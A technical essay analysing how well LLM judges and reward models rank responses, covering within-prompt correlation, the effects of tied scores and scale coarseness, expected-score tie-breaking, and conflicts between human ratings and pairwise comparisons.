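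The size of the gap also depends on the choice of responses. Landesberg used the same method, rating each response separately, on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, and found a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 and a recovery of 86.7%.

Calibration can widen the gap between the two kinds of agreement. Landesberg's isotonic calibration raised the five judges' pooled correlation by about 23% and their within-prompt correlation by 10%, but it did not raise their recovery. So a developer who reports only the within-prompt correlation could still mistake a change of scale for better ranking.

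This kind of calibration also barely changed the GPT-5 judge's accuracy on untied pairs, which was 66.3% before and 66.5% after. A more flexible method that also used other information about the responses reduced accuracy to 58.8%. Landesberg attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the method learned patterns from the calibration data that did not hold elsewhere.

### How bad responses flatter a judge

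Every prompt in the main dataset also has a fifth response, a deliberately bad one from a Llama model. Landesberg left it out of the main test, then added it to see how much the results would improve.

| Measure | Four ordinary responses | With the bad response added |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

The judge had an easier task, and it correctly ordered 98.2% of the untied pairs that included a bad response. It was no better at telling the ordinary responses apart. In a further analysis with different mixtures of easy and hard pairs, the pooled correlation rose as high as 0.89.

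Leaving out ties makes the effect on pairwise accuracy larger. Five responses make ten pairs, four of which include the bad response. But GPT-5 often gave two ordinary responses the same score, and those pairs are excluded. An overall accuracy of 88.2% implies that about two-thirds of the remaining pairs include a bad response. The 88.2% figure therefore mostly measures whether GPT-5 can recognise an unhelpful answer.

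Recovery rises because random choice is now a much weaker baseline, since it picks the bad response a fifth of the time. In Sood's sample, the unhelpful responses had reference labels about 0.65 lower than the base model's. If the difference is similar in the larger dataset, the average quality of a random choice falls from 0.76 among four responses to about 0.63 among five.

A judge could then recover about 60% of the possible gain by avoiding the bad response and choosing at random among the other four. If it chose among those four as GPT-5 did in the main test, it would recover about 68%, close to the 67.2% that Landesberg reports. So nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from rejecting a response that no developer would have considered.

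Accuracy on easy pairs matters when a system sometimes produces terrible responses, because the judge needs to catch them, and GPT-5 does this reliably. But if the candidates all come from competent models, the relevant accuracy is 67.6%, and a developer who relied on the higher figure would overestimate how often the judge is right.

### Evidence from people

Jiang and colleagues mainly study how similar different language models' responses are, but they also collected a large set of human labels. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains requests with no single correct answer that people had sent to a chatbot. One example is a request for a Google advertisement for mobile car cleaning in two short sentences.

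The researchers chose 15 varied responses to each of 50 prompts, and 25 people rated each response from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750 ratings. The researchers also formed 10 pairs of responses to each prompt. For each pair, 25 people said which response was much better or slightly better, or marked the two as "similar", which gave another 12,500 labels. The 2,296 participants were all fluent English speakers recruited online.

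They compared the average human labels with three kinds of automatic score:

- For 56 language models, the score was based on perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds the wording of a response. Less surprising responses scored higher.
- Six reward models gave their usual scores.
- There were four LLM judges, or more exactly two models with two sets of instructions each. The models were GPT-4o and Prometheus, an open model trained to judge responses. One set of instructions asked about overall quality and the other about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

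These systems scored each response separately, so for each pair, Jiang and colleagues subtracted one response's score from the other's and correlated the difference with people's preferences. The study is a useful test because the same kind of score has to match both human ratings and human comparisons.

The table gives the correlations for four of the 66 scoring methods. The "similar" ratings exclude responses that people rated unusually high or low. The "similar" pairs are the 65% that annotators most often called similar. The contested sets contain the 16% of ratings and the 65% of pairs that people disagreed on most.

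| Scoring method | Ratings: all (750) | Ratings: similar (598) | Ratings: contested (120) | Pairs: all (500) | Pairs: similar (325) | Pairs: contested (325) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B v0.2 reward model | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
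| Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The rating correlations are pooled across all prompts, over 50 × 15 = 750 responses. Jiang and colleagues call the correlations Pearson in the text but Spearman in the table captions. This inconsistency hardly affects a comparison between ratings and pairs, because the captions use the same name for both formats, but it is a reason not to compare these numbers directly with Landesberg's.

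How GPT-4o compares with the perplexity scores of the 56 language models depends heavily on the format. On ratings, with the instructions about overall quality, GPT-4o has a higher correlation with people than any of the perplexity scores, the best of which reaches 0.40. On pairs, its correlation is lower than all of theirs, the lowest of which is 0.31.

The other LLM judges also did worse on pairs than on ratings, as did five of the six reward models. The reward models' average correlation was 0.33 for ratings and 0.20 for pairs. QRM-Gemma dropped the most, from 0.33 to 0.05. If its errors roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.05 means it orders about 52% of pairs correctly. GPT-4o's 0.24 corresponds to about 58%.

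The exception among the reward models is a Nemotron-based model from Nvidia, whose correlation was 0.08 for ratings and 0.16 for pairs. Most of the 56 language models also did slightly better on pairs. In human data, then, some judges do better on ratings and others on pairs, so a low correlation with ratings doesn't rule out a higher one with pairs.

Several things could explain why GPT-4o and most of the reward models did worse on pairs. Differences between prompts can raise a judge's correlation with human ratings without improving its performance on pairs. GPT-4o gives only whole numbers from 1 to 5, so it must tie many pairs, whereas perplexity scores almost never tie. People also did a different task for pairs, and they may not compare responses the same way they rate them.

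Another analysis by Jiang and colleagues gives some indirect evidence for the influence of prompts. They kept only the 40% of responses with the most similar human ratings. When they chose these within each prompt, which still allowed differences between prompts, the average correlation fell only from 0.33 to 0.30 for the reward models and from 0.31 to 0.23 for the LLM judges. When they chose from all responses together, which also removes most of the differences between prompts, it fell to 0.10 for the reward models and 0.12 for the LLM judges.

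Much of the original correlation therefore seems to come from differences between prompts. The comparison isn't decisive, because the second method also leaves a narrower range of ratings overall. Computing the within-prompt correlation for all 750 responses would test this more directly.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that automatic scores match human ratings less well when responses are similar in quality or when people disagree about them. The results support this, but they don't show that judges make larger errors on such responses. For example, if the spread of human ratings shrank by 30% while a judge's errors stayed the same, a correlation of 0.43 would fall to about 0.32.

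Disagreement among annotators has a similar effect, because the average human preference is then close to neutral and a few different annotators could have reversed it. This may partly explain why GPT-4o's correlation on contested pairs is close to zero. It can't fully explain it, because the perplexity of Llama 3.1 70B still has a correlation of 0.29 with human preferences on the same pairs.

These are the most useful human data of the three studies, but they cover only 50 prompts, all open-ended. The researchers also chose the 15 responses to differ from one another. Several responses from one model would usually be more alike, and probably harder for judges to rank.

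### Are judges better at comparing than at measuring?

Sood seems to contradict much of this by concluding that developers should treat LLM judges mainly as "comparators" and not as "cardinal rulers". Sood's evidence is the public sample from Causal Judge Evaluation, in which GPT-4.1-nano is the judge.

The judge's ratings in that sample are poor measurements. On a scale from 0 to 1, 61% of them are exactly 0.85. Their correlation with the 480 reference labels is 0.39, and their mean absolute error is 0.155. Giving every response the average reference label would have produced a slightly lower squared error than the judge's ratings did.

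In Sood's set of 111,400 pairs, the judge agreed with the reference order 73.6% of the time when it gave the two responses different scores. This is closer to a correlation of 0.39 than it sounds, because a judge with that correlation should already order about 63% of pairs correctly, under the usual assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

The 73.6% accuracy figure also leaves out tied pairs, which make up about 40% of the total. When each tie counts as half right, accuracy is 64.1%, almost exactly what the correlation predicts. The pairwise results therefore reflect the same moderate agreement as the correlation and give no evidence of a separate ability to compare responses.

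These pairs also don't test the comparison that matters for choosing a response, which is between responses to the same prompt. All 480 responses come from the base model, apparently one per prompt, so few if any pairs share a prompt. A judge could order many pairs correctly by recognising which prompts usually get good responses, as the translation sentinels did.

Of the 49 pairs that share a prompt, the judge tied 23 and ordered 22 of the other 26 correctly (84.6%). This would be good evidence if the pairs were typical.

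| Response compared with the base model's | Pairs | Untied pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the base model | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Same model with different instructions | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 20 | 18 | 18 |

Eighteen of the 26 untied pairs include a deliberately unhelpful response, and the judge ordered all 18 correctly. It ordered only four of the other eight correctly. With so few pairs, its true accuracy on pairs like these eight could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 78%. If ties count as half right, its accuracy on all 29 pairs without a deliberately unhelpful response is 50%, the same as chance.

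Sood points out that ties can be informative, because it is sensible for a judge to tie close pairs and decide obvious ones. That is fair, particularly for the clones, whose average quality was almost the same as the base model's. But if a judge reliably recognises only deliberately unhelpful responses, there is still no evidence that it can choose between two good ones. The sample contains only ratings of single responses, so it also cannot show whether GPT-4.1-nano would do better if it saw both responses at once.

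## How much of the gap comes from tied scores?

Many judges give both responses in a pair the same score, which leaves the choice between them to chance. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 tied 66.5% of the pairs. It ordered 67.6% of the untied pairs correctly, but only 55.2% of all pairs if each tie counts as half right. If t is the tie rate and p is the accuracy on untied pairs, then

accuracy with ties half right = (1 − t)p + t/2.

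With t = 0.665 and p = 0.676, this gives 55.9%. Landesberg's figure is slightly lower, probably because the reference labels also tie 16.1% of pairs and he counts those as half right too. Subtracting the 50% from guessing leaves (1 − t)(p − ½), so tying two-thirds of pairs cuts a judge's advantage over guessing to a third. For GPT-5, the advantage falls from 17.6 points to 5.9.

### Where the ties come from

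Landesberg asked GPT-5 for a whole number from 0 to 100, but its answers took only about 20 different values, as if it were rounding to the nearest five. Suppose a judge's unrounded scores for two responses are d points apart, where d is less than 5. Rounding to the nearest five then makes the scores equal with probability 1 − d/5, if their position on the scale is random. Scores 3 points apart would tie 40% of the time, and scores 1 point apart would tie 80%.

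GPT-5 also compresses the scale, so its scores differ by only 1.8 points on average when the reference labels differ by 10. Two scores exactly 1.8 points apart would tie 64% of the time after rounding, which is close to the measured tie rate.

If a judge used twenty values equally often, two independent scores would match only 5% of the time. In general, the chance of a match is the sum of the squares of each value's share of the scores. In the sample that Sood analysed, GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of responses the same score. Ties at that score account for 0.61², or 37%, of all pairs, and 40% of pairs tied in total. How evenly a judge spreads its scores can therefore matter more than how many values it uses.

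In best-of-four selection, ties can leave no basis for choosing. Four responses make six pairs. All six tie if the scores are all equal, but otherwise at most three can. For an average of 66.5% of pairs to tie, GPT-5 must have given all four responses the same score on at least a third of the prompts. Landesberg also reports that two or more responses shared the top score on 99% of prompts. Even if the best response were always among them, choosing at random would find it on at most about 42% of prompts, because the chance is a quarter when all four tie and at most half when two or three share the top score.

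### Four ways to count a tie

The rule for counting ties can decide which of two judges looks better. Suppose people prefer one response in 10 pairs and rate the two responses equally in another 5. A coarse judge orders 5 of the first 10 pairs correctly, orders 1 wrongly and ties 4. It also ties 4 of the 5 pairs that people tied. A fine judge never ties and orders 8 of the first 10 correctly.

| If the judge ties a pair, the pair is | Coarse judge | Fine judge |
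|---|---|---|
| left out | 5/6 = 83% | 8/10 = 80% |
| half right | 7/10 = 70% | 8/10 = 80% |
| wrong | 5/10 = 50% | 8/10 = 80% |
| right if people also tied it, otherwise wrong | 9/15 = 60% | 8/15 = 53% |

The first three rules ignore pairs that people rated equally. The coarse judge wins under two of the four rules and loses under the other two.

All four rules have been used in practice. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists the versions of Kendall's tau used since 2010 in an annual contest for automatic translation metrics. The organisers left ties out in 2013, used a formula equivalent to half credit from 2014 to 2016, and counted a metric's ties as errors in most other years up to 2020. The paper proposes the fourth rule, which gives a metric credit for scoring two equally good translations the same.

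Half credit is the natural rule for choosing a response, because a developer has to pick one and can do no better than toss a coin when the scores are equal. Girrbach and colleagues point out that this rule can inflate a judge's score, but the score still matches how often the developer would end up with the better response. For example, a judge that orders 40% of pairs correctly and 10% wrongly, and ties the rest, gets 65%, and a developer using it would pick the better response 65% of the time. The fourth rule makes more sense when "equally good" is a useful answer, such as when checking whether a new version of a model has changed anything.

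The other two rules are easier to exploit. Leaving ties out rewards a judge for tying the hard pairs, while counting them as errors rewards it for guessing. On English–German translations, the metric MaTESe had a tau of −0.46 when ties counted as errors, and breaking its ties at random raised the figure to about 0.15 without adding any information about quality.

If a metric gives every translation of a segment the same score, the tau-b correlation is undefined, and in practice the segment drops out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues grouped Metric-X's scores into a few buckets, its average tau-b rose greatly because many of the difficult segments dropped out. Dropped segments also put MaTESe ahead of Metric-X in the 2022 results, by 0.281 to 0.270. MaTESe's average covered 773 segments, compared with 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 segments, Metric-X led by 0.296 to 0.281.

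### Tie calibration

The fourth rule puts fine-grained metrics at a disadvantage. In the English–German data, human raters gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs, usually because neither had an error, while Metric-X did so in only 0.7%. A metric like this can't get credit for ties unless small differences in its scores count as ties.

Deutsch and colleagues introduced tie calibration, which treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold. They tried the score differences found in the data as thresholds and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. The best threshold was 0.04 for Metric-X and 4 points for GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score out of 100.

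The rankings depend heavily on how ties are scored. GEMBA-GPT-4 came first of 18 under tau-b, fifteenth when its ties counted as errors, and sixth under the fourth rule with tie calibration. Metric-X came first under the fourth rule with tie calibration, scoring 60.5%, but a dummy metric that tied every pair scored 53.4%.

The threshold is chosen on the same data used to rank the metrics, and it may not work on other data. One metric's threshold transferred well between the 2021 and 2022 English–German data, but not between the two years of Chinese–English data. The share of human ties in the Chinese–English data rose from 23% to 41%. Thresholds can also produce inconsistent ties. If a difference of 1 counts as a tie, then scores of 1 and 2 tie, and so do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not.

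Tie calibration can add ties but can't remove them, so it doesn't help an LLM judge that already has too many. It can, however, make a comparison between such a judge and a fine-grained metric fair. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024) used it this way on responses to 20 kinds of task. People and GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 3 for correctness. On the English tasks, people gave both responses the same score in 56% of pairs, and GPT-4 did so in 52%.

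GPT-4's accuracy under the fourth rule was 81% with a reference answer in its prompt and 62% without one. Both figures come from pairs that can include responses to different prompts, so they don't directly measure how well GPT-4 chooses between two responses to the same prompt.

### Do finer scales help?

A scale with more points might reduce ties. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges rate the two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, once from 1 to 5 and once from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with GPT-4's preferences. Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the response GPT-4 preferred got the higher rating, and lenient agreement also counts ties. The difference between them is the tie rate, and their average is the accuracy when each tie counts as half right.

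| Judge | Scale | Strict | Lenient | Tie rate | Ties half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 92.6% | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 88.3% | 27.1% | 74.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 85.9% | 69.0% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 68.1% | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Average of 12 judges | 1–5 | 33.8% | 87.0% | 53.2% | 60.4% |
| Average of 12 judges | 1–10 | 43.2% | 78.8% | 35.6% | 61.0% |

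The finer scale removed a third of the ties but barely improved accuracy. On average, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose by 9.4 points and the share of wrongly ordered pairs by 8.2, so the extra decisions were only slightly more accurate than chance. Llama 3 70B improved somewhat, but InternLM2.5 halved its ties with no benefit, even though its strict agreement doubled.

One likely reason is that the ratings are unstable. When Girrbach and colleagues repeated each rating ten times, even the most consistent judges gave their most common answer in only 70% to 80% of runs, and some did so in only about 40%. A one-point difference on a ten-point scale may therefore be due to chance.

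The scale that best matches human ratings may differ from the one that produces the fewest ties. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human and model scores with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson correlation, falls if one side's scores are consistently higher. Agreement was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.

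This doesn't show that a scale of 0 to 5 is best for ranking responses, because Li and colleagues didn't measure order within prompts. Their items range from toxicity judgments to summaries, so differences between tasks can raise the agreement. They also allowed fractional scores on every scale, so the study tests the range of the scores and not their coarseness. A judge limited to whole numbers from 0 to 5 would tie more often. Even for absolute agreement, the best scale varied. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale, at 0.570 compared with 0.517 for 0 to 5. A developer who wants to rank responses should compare scales on pairs that share a prompt.

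### Using the judge's probabilities

Before a language model acting as a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, but the usual method keeps only the most likely one. Suppose the probabilities for response A are 60% for an 8 and 40% for a 9, and those for response B are 60% for an 8 and 40% for a 7. Both responses therefore get an 8. The expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, breaks the tie because it is 8.4 for A and 7.6 for B.

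Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on RewardBench and on MT-Bench pairs where the human annotators were unanimous. They counted ties as half right. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which covered four judges and several prompt formats. These are the results for two of the judges when they rated each response separately from 1 to 9, without writing out any reasoning first:

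| Judge | Test set | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Nearly all of the gain on RewardBench comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied 17% of pairs, and the expected score ordered 72% of those correctly. Coin tosses would order 50% correctly, so breaking ties with the expected score adds 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 points out of 7.1. The judges' score probabilities therefore contained useful information about many of the tied pairs.

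Using the most likely score, GPT-4o tied slightly more pairs on a 99-point scale than on the 9-point scale (20%), and its accuracy fell to 81.7%.

Asking for written reasoning before the score can undo some of the benefit of using expected scores. The reasoning concentrates the probability on fewer numbers, probably because the score then follows from a single line of argument. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with expected scores was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without. The difference for GPT-4o was under one percentage point. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one reasoning prompt per format, and models trained to reason at length may behave differently.

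*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines expected scores with a finer scale. The judge rates a response out of 100, and the method computes the expected score and converts it back to a five-point scale. This is meant to reduce conflicts between the judge's separate ratings of responses and its direct comparisons of them. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of pairs in conflict fell from 23.32% to 14.89%.

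Most of that improvement doesn't depend on TrustJudge's refinements, because an older way of computing expected scores already reduced conflicts to 15.77%. In a separate breakdown, switching from a 5-point to a 100-point scale after introducing expected scores reduced conflicts by 1.5 to 2 percentage points for three judges but increased them by almost one percentage point for Llama-3.1-70B.

Fewer conflicts also don't necessarily mean better judgments. A pair counts as a conflict if the ratings tie and the comparison does not, so breaking ties tends to reduce conflicts even when neither verdict is right. Wang, Song and colleagues checked whether TrustJudge's ratings or ordinary ratings were closer to reference scores that people had reviewed. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge's were closer in 51.8% of cases with Llama-3.1-70B and 45.4% with the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which is weak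 evidence of any gain in accuracy.

Girrbach and colleagues tested two other ways to get a fine-grained score from inside the model. In the first, they asked the model whether the response was good and used the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. In the second, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the numbers the model computes while processing the text (its internal activations). The table gives their results for Phi-4. The last column compares Phi-4's ranking of responses from 22 models with GPT-5-mini's ranking, averaged over 1,000 prompts.

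| Score from Phi-4 | Accuracy on pairs | Correlation with single ratings | Rank correlation within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, ties broken at random | 74% | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Expected score | 80% | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Probability of "yes" | 76% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Probe | 80% | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The probe orders pairs better than the ordinary rating does but matches single ratings much worse, the reverse of the usual complaint about judges. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that its training pushes scores towards the two ends of the scale. That lowers a Pearson correlation but need not change the order of any pair. The probe may also have benefited from training on preference data from the same source as the ranking prompts.

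None of these methods works for every model. With Qwen3 14B, expected scores reduced accuracy on pairs from 74% to 64%, and their correlation with GPT-5-mini's rankings was −0.15. The probability of "yes" and the probe both reached 78% with the same model, so the model contained useful information that its score probabilities did not reflect.

### What remains when the ties are gone

Landesberg tested whether coarse scores caused GPT-5's poor choices by rounding the scores to 20 levels. The scores already took only about 20 values, so rounding could hardly have changed anything. On 3,741 prompts, the tie rate went from 65.1% to 65.2% and recovery stayed at 20.7%. Landesberg concludes that coarse scoring doesn't fully explain the poor choices, but the test doesn't show what would happen if GPT-5 gave finer scores.

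In a simulation that held the judge's underlying noise fixed, recovery was 57.6% with a continuous scale, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. A 20-level scale therefore reduces recovery only slightly if the judge makes good use of the levels, but a five-level scale reduces it substantially.

In Landesberg's test, averaging five ratings per response reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy by only three percentage points. Rescoring only the top two responses, and only when their scores were less than 10 points apart, achieved most of that gain. Accuracy was 51.0% with an average of 7.7 ratings per prompt, compared with 51.4% for full averaging, which used 20.

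Breaking ties by response length raised recovery but lowered accuracy on untied pairs. Both can happen even if no decision gets worse. Suppose a judge ties 60% of pairs and orders 75% of the rest correctly. If every tie is then broken by length, and 55% of them correctly, accuracy on untied pairs falls from 75% to 63% because they now include the hard pairs the judge had tied. If each tie is instead counted as half right, accuracy across all pairs rises from 60% to 63%. The adjustment may also have reversed some pairs that weren't tied, so part of the fall in Landesberg's data could reflect worse decisions.

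Differences in tie rates explain some of the differences between judges. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.2 on untied pairs, but it tied 59.7% of pairs, while GPT-5.2 tied 24.8%. If each tie counts as half right, accuracy is about 61% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 70% for GPT-5.2. The other three judges in that comparison had tie rates similar to Claude Sonnet 4's, between 55% and 61%, yet their recovery ranged from 18.6% to 43.6%. Even GPT-5.2, which had the fewest ties, had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70, compared with a pooled correlation of 0.87.

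For the GPT-5 judge, a rough estimate is that ties lower accuracy by 3 to 12 percentage points. Its within-prompt correlation predicts 58.6% accuracy without ties, about 3 points above the measured 55.2%. This difference probably understates the effect of ties, because they also lower the correlation. If GPT-5 ordered its tied pairs as accurately as the others, it would reach 67.6%, a gain of about 12 points. Finer scoring alone would probably gain less, since tied pairs tend to be closer in quality, although asking for a direct comparison might draw out more information. Even at 67.6%, the judge would misorder about a third of pairs.

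## Do people's own ratings and comparisons give the same order?

So far, the correct order of a pair has mostly come from people's ratings of the two responses. People can also compare the responses directly, and many benchmarks use those comparisons as labels. If the two kinds of label conflict, a judge cannot match both. Bansal and colleagues ran the first large test for such conflicts on language model responses and found them in about 60% of pairs. Most involve a tie, and ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the rest.

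### Most conflicts involve a tie

Bansal and colleagues used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the 1,000 responses one at a time, and thirteen others compared the two responses in each pair, so the study doesn't test whether one person's ratings match their own comparisons. Four people labelled each item, and the researchers combined three of those labels, using the majority verdict for comparisons and the average for ratings. In their published examples, they rounded the average to a whole number.

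| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

People's ratings and comparisons match on 40.6% of pairs and conflict on 59.4%. On 45% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. On another 14.2%, the higher-rated response lost the comparison. These reversals are about a third of the 41.5% of pairs where both formats picked a winner, compared with the half expected if the labels were unrelated.

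GPT-3.5-Turbo both rated and compared the responses in 42,000 pairs, and its labels conflicted on 58% of them. (The paper's text swaps the figures for people and the model, but its tables are clear.) Its ratings and comparisons picked opposite winners in 8.9% of all pairs, and in 38% of the pairs where both picked a winner. The comparison prompt didn't offer "equal" as an answer. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the model's choice flipped, so its ties reflect sensitivity to order more than a judgment that the responses were equally good.

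The labels from human ratings and comparisons match only slightly more often than chance, which would give matches on 33% of pairs given how common each label is. However, people who do the same task don't agree very well either. A fourth person's comparisons agreed with the majority verdict only 62.7% of the time, counting a pair as half an agreement when only one of the two verdicts was a tie. Under the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time.

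Changing the format therefore seems to cause little more disagreement than changing the person. The format probably has some effect, though, because the two figures aren't fully comparable. The table combines three people's labels on both sides, which should raise agreement. The comparison also lacks a control in which a second group of people rates the same responses separately. Random error could also produce the reversals. If each format matched a shared true order on 78% of pairs, with independent errors, the two formats would give opposite orders for about a third of pairs.

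Rounding can also make ratings and comparisons disagree. Average ratings of 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5, which creates a tie. In one published example, three people rated the first response 6, 7 and 5, and three rated the second 7, 6 and 7. The averages of 6 and 6.67 rounded to 6 and 7, which favored the second response. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the first, so one different vote would have removed the conflict. Pairs that the two formats ordered differently also tended to have close ratings, with an average difference of 1.28 points, compared with 1.58 for pairs ordered the same way. The smallest possible difference between rounded ratings that aren't tied is 1 point.

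The conflict rate barely changed when the researchers chose a different three of the four annotators. In a smaller test with GPT-4, it was 50%. Counted the same way, the rate was 23% for Llama-3.1-70B in Wang and colleagues' 2025 study, before they applied TrustJudge. They used responses from models of varying ability, balanced across score levels, so the quality gaps were probably larger than those between several responses from Alpaca.

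That later test measured a language model's consistency, not people's. Jiang and colleagues have better data for repeating the human test, because 25 people labelled each item in both formats. If people also rated both responses in a compared pair, averaging their labels could remove most of the random error and show how much of the conflict remains.

### Seeing both responses can change what matters

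Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their labels. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, using the word "peeling" and naming PersonX and PersonY once each. Both responses broke these rules. One was a short question about who is better at peeling oranges, and the other was a longer story that gave away the answer.

Three people rated the short response 4, 4 and 5. The long response got 2, 1 and 2, and its raters listed the rules it had broken. But two of the three people who compared the responses preferred the long one. One of them liked that it turned the task into a riddle and found the short one "kind of boring in comparison".

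Bansal and colleagues conclude that people marked the long response down for its density when rating it, but favoured it for that density when comparing the two responses. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with people rating denser responses higher and caring more about accuracy in comparisons. One example can't show which pattern is more common. A simpler explanation of this case is that both responses broke the rules, so the rules gave people little basis for choosing and they chose on style.

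Psychologists studied such reversals long before language models. *The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) reports an experiment in which people valued second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary would pay $24 on average for the smaller one and $20 for the larger one. People who saw both valued the larger one more.

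Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so 10,000 means little without something to compare it with. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. Putting the dictionaries side by side makes the number of entries easy to judge, so people give it more weight.

In another experiment, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The larger set contains everything in the smaller one, so preferring the smaller set is hard to defend as a matter of taste. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later reviewed many studies with similar reversals and argued that the same account explains them.

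The finding has replicated fairly well. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk, describes a replication of Hsee's 1998 studies with 403 people. People again valued the lesser option more when they judged the options separately, by between 0.32 and 0.99 standard deviations. The replication found weaker evidence that people prefer the better option when they see both.

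Something similar probably happens with language model responses. A summary that leaves out two important facts may look fine alone, but the omission is obvious next to a summary that includes them. A spelling mistake is visible either way. This would favour comparisons, but *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) argues that they also amplify unimportant differences in tone or style.

Another test by Bansal and colleagues helps separate the effect of seeing both responses from the effect of using a rating scale. Annotators saw both responses and rated each from 1 to 7. The order of these ratings conflicted with that of the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, so using the same scale didn't remove the conflict. This fits Hsee's account, but annotators didn't repeat the separate ratings, so random error remains a possible explanation.

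Whether people choose between options or give each a number can also change the order. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite a 1971 study in which people chose one option over another but gave the second a higher number. They argue that people often have no settled preference and form one while answering, especially on ambiguous or value-laden questions. They accept that this is less of a problem when one response is clearly better.

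### Averages and majorities can pick different winners

Ratings and comparisons can conflict even if every person is consistent. Suppose three people rate responses A and B from 1 to 5, and each prefers the response they rate higher.

| Person | Rating of A | Rating of B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | B |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Combined | 3.67 (average) | 3.00 (average) | B, by two to one |

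A judge that predicts average ratings perfectly would score A at 3.67 and B at 3.00. Its mean absolute error would be zero, but it would rank A above B even though most raters prefer B.

The three rating differences, A minus B, are +4, −1 and −1. Their mean is +0.67, so A has the higher average rating, but their median is −1, so the majority prefers B. The average and the majority can favour different responses only when the differences are skewed, for example when a few people strongly prefer one response and more people slightly prefer the other. This wouldn't happen if the differences followed a symmetric bell curve.

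The average is a better guide than the majority if person 1 noticed a dangerous error in B, but if person 1 simply dislikes B's style, a developer might reasonably choose the response that most users prefer. Bansal and colleagues averaged ratings but combined comparisons by majority vote, so this difference may have produced some of their reversals.

It also affects reward models, which developers usually train by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to many people's comparisons. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−βL), where L is that person's rating of A minus their rating of B, and β is how reliably they choose the response they rate higher. For the three people above, A's average chance of winning depends on β.

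| β | A's average chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 2 | 41% |
| No randomness | 33% |

With enough data, the fitted model scores A above B only if A wins more than half of the comparisons. It therefore agrees with the average ratings when β is 0.5 or 1, and with the majority when β is 2. Some randomness in people's choices helps here because it reflects how strongly they feel. Person 1 almost always chooses A, while the other two sometimes choose it too. If everyone always chose the response they preferred, a strong preference would count the same as a weak one.

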